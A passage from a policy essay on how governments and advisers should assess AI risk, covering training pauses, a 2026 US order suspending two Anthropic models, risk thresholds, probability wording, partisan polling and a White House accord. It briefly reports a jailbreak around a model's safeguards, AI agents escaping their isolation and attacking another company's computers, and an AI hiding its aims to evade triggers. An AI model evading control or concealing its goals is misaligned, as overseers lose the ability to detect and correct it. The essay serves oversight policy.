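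These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop part of its training at short notice and find and repair real faults during the pause, but weak evidence that it would stop for long. The training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI released its most capable model between them. In both cases the company judged for itself when it was safe to resume.

### The June directive

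The United States government had no published trigger when it intervened in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter received on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

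The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the partner that reported it. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a jailbreak this narrow, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

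The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports. Four days later, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

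The directive had some of the strengths of a staged policy. Officials acted quickly on a warning, restored access first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, and ended the measure after 18 days. But nobody outside the government could tell what had triggered it or what would end it. The condition Anthropic accepted is also so vague that officials could say at almost any time that the company had failed to meet it. The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over federal agencies' use of its models, so observers could not easily rule out a political motive. A published threshold would have protected both sides from that suspicion. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law.

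Even a careful definition can miss such a case. Shortly before the directive, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The directive did not count, because the two models were already on the market. A government that had tied its plans to the same wording would not have acted, even though the order shut down both models worldwide.

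### Triggers that come too late, and measures that stay too long

A trigger is useful only if its signpost changes before the harm occurs. In the Hugging Face case, a government waiting for a confirmed incident would have lost almost two months after the first signs of trouble. It could react sooner by counting near misses, or by planting test violations and measuring how many the monitors overlook. If they overlook one in five, officials have a reason to restrict the AI system before anything goes wrong.

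Some dangers may not show up in any signpost in time to act. If an AI hid its aims, as in the Take-Off scenario, it might never set off any of the triggers in the table. A government that takes this possibility seriously has to put some protections in place before any trigger is met, such as keeping AI agents away from the controls of power stations.

Temporary measures have the opposite problem, since an emergency power that officials find convenient can easily become routine, particularly if the law never requires them to justify keeping it. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. According to Gold, OpenAI replied that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

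An expiry date forces officials to decide whether to keep a measure, but not every measure should have one. If a restriction is expensive and officials could quickly reimpose it, it should lapse unless they renew it. If lifting a restriction could allow irreversible harm, it should stay until someone shows that it is no longer needed. The legislature should choose between these defaults when it passes the measure, before companies and agencies build their plans around it.

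Thresholds will sometimes be wrong, so a government needs a way to correct them. Mengesha and colleagues note that in climate negotiations, disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether it has been crossed, can block joint action. To prevent this, the government can name in advance the body whose measurement counts, and change thresholds only at scheduled reviews or with published reasons. If a model reaches a threshold that now looks too low, officials should still take the agreed action and apply the corrected threshold from the next model.

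## Organising and explaining the judgment under political pressure

Somebody has to watch the signposts, check the claims and tell the minister when the plan is wrong. Institutions often make these tasks everyone's responsibility, so nobody in particular has to act on what the institution learns, as happened after Britain's MERS exercise in 2016.

### Who does the work

One named official should be responsible for the written assessment, including its estimates, its signposts and the date of its next review. She needs to be senior enough to see the minister when the news is unwelcome. She shouldn't also be responsible for attracting AI investment, because that would create a conflict of interest. A campaigner against AI would be an equally poor choice.

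The owner needs technical staff who can check a claim themselves, for instance by rerunning a test or reading its transcripts. When METR published three very different time horizons for one model, a department without such staff would have had to accept whichever figure a trusted adviser preferred. A small country can share staff with its allies or pay a university, as long as the people who check a company's claims don't depend on that company for work.

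The owner should also assign two critics, one to argue that the current estimate is too high and one to argue that it is too low. If the only critic's job is to find overlooked dangers, the department will tend to raise its estimate at every review. The owner should give each role to someone who already holds the view, if she can find one. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate on instruction, and found that the sincere dissenters stimulated better ideas.

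Dissent needs protection because disagreeing with a minister's preferred policy can damage a career. A dissenter should write her own paragraph, with her own probability, and that paragraph should appear in both the full assessment and the summary the minister reads. Someone other than the owner should decide the dissenter's next promotion.

Everyone who gives an estimate should also record short-run predictions, each with a date and a probability. If an adviser makes 20 unrelated predictions and gives each an 80 per cent chance, about 16 should come true. If only 10 do, she was almost certainly overconfident, because an adviser whose 80 per cent estimates were accurate would get 10 or fewer right only about 0.3 per cent of the time. This record helps the minister interpret her when she says 80 per cent, but it doesn't show whether she is right about 2100, since the Forecasting Research Institute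 found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates.

An institution should review its estimate on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, and also whenever a trigger is reached or a result arrives that somebody had marked in advance as important. If it reviews the estimate only after frightening news, it will miss evidence that appears in quiet months.

### What Britain's institute can and cannot check

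The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that a model could evade control. Few other governments can do this with their own staff. A minister with such a team can ask it about a company's claim before repeating it in public.

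The institute can test a company's models only if the company agrees. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had still not let it test their models before release, although they had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit five months earlier. By the end of that year the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether the models were safe. A company can still decide which model the institute sees, when, and for how long. It could also refuse the next test, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. Nobody has shown that this has softened the institute's findings, but outsiders can't rule it out.

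The institute's independence is also limited because it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want AI to grow the economy. When they renamed the institute, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The department was therefore testing a company's products while hoping to benefit from them.

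Britain has a better model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the government's budgets. A 2011 law gives it a right to the information it needs from the government, and it publishes its forecasts whether or not the chancellor likes them. Parliament could give the AI institute similar freedom to publish, along with a legal right to test models. This would remove two reasons to doubt what the institute publishes, though it would not make the tests any better.

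### Words that readers misread

A sound judgment is little use if the minister misunderstands it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official then asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

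Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings. "Probable", for example, would mean about 75 per cent, give or take 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted partly because they thought numbers would make guesses look like measurements. The worry is fair, but a range can show that an estimate is rough, whereas "serious possibility" hid a disagreement between the people who wrote it.

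The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried hardest to solve this problem. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues) describes the IPCC's first guidance for all its working groups, written for its 2001 report. The guidance tied levels of confidence to probabilities, so that "very low confidence" meant a chance of 0 to 5 per cent and "medium confidence" meant 33 to 67 per cent. This left authors with no clear way to distinguish a claim that was probably false from one that nobody had studied.

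The IPCC later separated the two ideas. Under guidance it adopted in 2010, authors express confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. They express likelihood on a different scale, which they normally use only when they have enough confidence in a probability to give one:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
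| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with very high confidence. An adviser might also put the chance of some AI disaster at 50 per cent, but only because she knows almost nothing about it. Research could change her estimate of the disaster a great deal but would not change the odds for the coin, so the two statements should lead to different behaviour.

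Officials should state likelihood separately from confidence, as the IPCC does, but they should not copy its vocabulary, because only numbers are precise enough for rare disasters. On the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" covers both the median sceptic's estimate of a 0.12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and a chance of one in a billion. "Very unlikely" covers both 0.5 and 8 per cent, which could justify quite different policies.

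Experiments show that readers misunderstand phrases such as "very likely" even when an official definition exists. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave more than 200 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Readers put "very likely" well below the intended 90 per cent and "very unlikely" well above 10. Giving them a table of definitions did little to correct this. Printing the numerical range beside the words helped more, and a later study in 24 countries found the same. A department that defines its terms only in an annex should therefore expect the definitions to have little effect.

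These lessons apply equally to alarming and reassuring sentences. Here is an alarming one that might appear in a briefing:

> Leading experts warn of a serious possibility that AI will wipe out humanity.

An adviser could replace it with this:

> In mid-2026, the median expert on a large panel put the chance that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent if progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. We have low confidence in these figures because there are no past cases and experts disagree widely.

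A complacent briefing might claim:

> There is no evidence that AI systems can escape human control.

A more accurate version would be:

> In July 2026, AI agents got out of the isolation their developer intended and attacked another company's computers. The developer began halting the tests on the day an alert exposed the activity. Investigators did not examine whether the agents could have avoided being shut down. We have low confidence in any estimate for more capable systems.

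Both replacements are longer and duller than the originals, and a minister's office will want to cut them. If the office keeps only one sentence, it should still contain the outcome, the date, and either the number or an admission that nobody has one.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People will object to discussing long-range AI risk at all, however carefully it is worded. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The objection is that attention is limited, so every headline about extinction takes some away from harms such as biased software or faked pornography.

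In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

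The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, without making them rate it as less capable of causing present harms. Every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, the equivalent group rated it 0.11 points higher. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any real loss of concern is probably small.

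These experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. If a regulator with 20 inspectors moves five to work on extinction risk, it has 15 left for everything else, however worried all 20 may be. Attention to nearer-term harms can also displace long-range risks. The AI entry in Britain's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, for instance, leaves out loss of control.

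Critics also say that warnings of extinction distract people by creating hype, which attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. A leader who suspects that one risk is crowding out another should compare staff numbers and budgets before and after the new work began, because headlines don't show whether resources have moved.

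### What the parties disagree about

Democrats and Republicans both worry about AI, but they differ on whether it is developing too fast and on how much competition with China matters. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans supported both aims. But about three-quarters of Democrats thought progress was too fast, compared with half of Republicans, and Republicans cared more about competing with countries such as China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

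AI regulation has support in both parties. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) reports that, among 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, 82 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In September, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) described a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

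*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll that asked directly about extinction. In it, 63 per cent of respondents saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. "A real possibility" is vague in the same way as Kent's "serious possibility". One respondent may have meant 40 per cent and another may have meant one in a million, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans think extinction is likely.

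Voters who disagree about slowing AI development may still agree on measures to keep AI under control, so an adviser should present the two questions separately. Otherwise, people who oppose a slowdown may feel obliged to deny the danger as well.

### The charge that risk talk serves incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to do this. Critics gained another argument in October 2026, when a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites a Semafor report that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. It also quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would suit the laboratories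 because each better model costs far more than the last.

The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and distrust the industry, and that business loses power as an issue becomes more prominent. The draft bill partly supports both views, because Anthropic was writing rules for its own industry but retreated once people could read them. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

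Opposition to the rules can be just as self-interested. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, which would reduce his company's chip sales. Since both sides have something to gain, a minister learns more by asking who would bear the cost of a particular rule. Suppose an annual audit costs £5 million. That is 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns £50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns £10 million. A law that applied to both would protect the larger company from the smaller one, while a law that exempted companies far behind the frontier would mostly burden the incumbents. Amodei says he wants such an exemption, but he leaves the threshold to a regulator, so critics have good reason to watch how the regulator sets it.

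If rival companies agreed to slow down together, a court might treat them as a cartel under competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Governments therefore can't avoid the capture problem by leaving the companies to arrange a slowdown among themselves.

### Autumn 2026

In his 12 September essay, which an earlier section assessed, Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did.

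Several of Dario Amodei's rivals supported him, though mostly in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

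President Trump refused. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and worried that China would gain from American restraint. In China, the Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold the country back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Sacks made much the same accusation against Anthropic, but on behalf of its American competitors rather than its Chinese ones.

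On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

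Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because outside audits could reveal a lot if the auditors are free to publish them. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the choice of term now signals a political position in Washington.

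### What a neutral adviser could have said

Suppose a British minister asked on 30 September what all this meant. Her adviser could have answered on one page (the probabilities are invented, to show the form):

- OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July without instructions. Confidence is high, because OpenAI and outside investigators agree on this.
- The executives' warnings add little to that evidence. They are responding to incidents and to faster progress that we have already counted, and a slowdown may suit some of them.
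- The accord creates no legal duty. The chance that all six companies will have named an outside auditor by the end of the year is about 50 per cent.
- The chance that a binding American limit on the pace of AI development will take effect this year is about 2 per cent.
- Whether a slowdown would make people safer depends on whether researchers can use the time and whether China would also slow down. Our advisers disagree about both, and their reasons are attached.
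- Britain's preparations don't depend on who wins this argument. The minister could ask the companies now to share their auditors' findings with the AI Security Institute. We will review this advice on 1 February.

The page takes no position on pacing, but it sets out what the minister can do. A neutral page that only repeated what each side believes would be useless to her.

Some of these points can already be checked. On 3 December the White House met the companies and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also made a weaker promise to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Meeting the dates is still voluntary, but outsiders can now see if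 a company misses one. The adviser should therefore raise her 50 per cent estimate somewhat, though a company could hire an auditor without naming it.

The executives have taken action as well as written essays. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has postponed training its next model, as an earlier section described. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. But smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for part of the delay.

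ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented METR's November findings as contradicting Amodei. METR was assessing the company in October, only weeks after his first essay and before the postponement. Its findings show that Anthropic had not slowed by then, but not whether the later measures will work.

Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal on 30 November. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so a regulator could not yet use it to compare them. OpenAI also hasn't said who would enforce the limit.

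US federal AI policy is still voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) states that a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials will produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February, the day of the adviser's review.

### An audit for outsiders

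Journalists, members of parliament and board members can use the table below to examine a ministry, company or campaign group. They should ask for documents written before the outcome was known, because anyone can give a good account of their reasoning afterwards. If they have time for only one question, they should ask what would make the institution raise its estimate and what would make it lower it. The quality of the answers doesn't prove whether the estimate is right.

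| Question | What to ask for | Sign that the institution is only taking a side |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the judgment? | A name and a dated assessment | Nobody does, or the owner's job depends on one answer |
| What exactly is the claim? | The outcome, date and conditions in writing | One phrase covers both fraud and extinction |
| How likely is it, and how good is the evidence? | A number or range, with a separate statement of confidence | Only phrases such as "real possibility" or "no evidence" |
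| Who checked the technical claims? | Notes by its own staff or an independent test | Press releases from companies or campaigners |
| What would change its mind? | Written examples in both directions | Every example would strengthen its present view |
| Has it ever changed its mind? | An old estimate and the reason for revising it | Every event has confirmed what it already thought |
| Who disagreed? | Dissent in the summary, in the dissenter's words | Unanimity, or dissent only in an annex |
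| How have its predictions done? | A full list with scores, including failures | A few successes quoted from memory |
| Who gains and who pays? | An answer that includes the institution itself | It questions only its opponents' motives |
| When will it look again? | A date and a list of triggers | "We keep this under review" |
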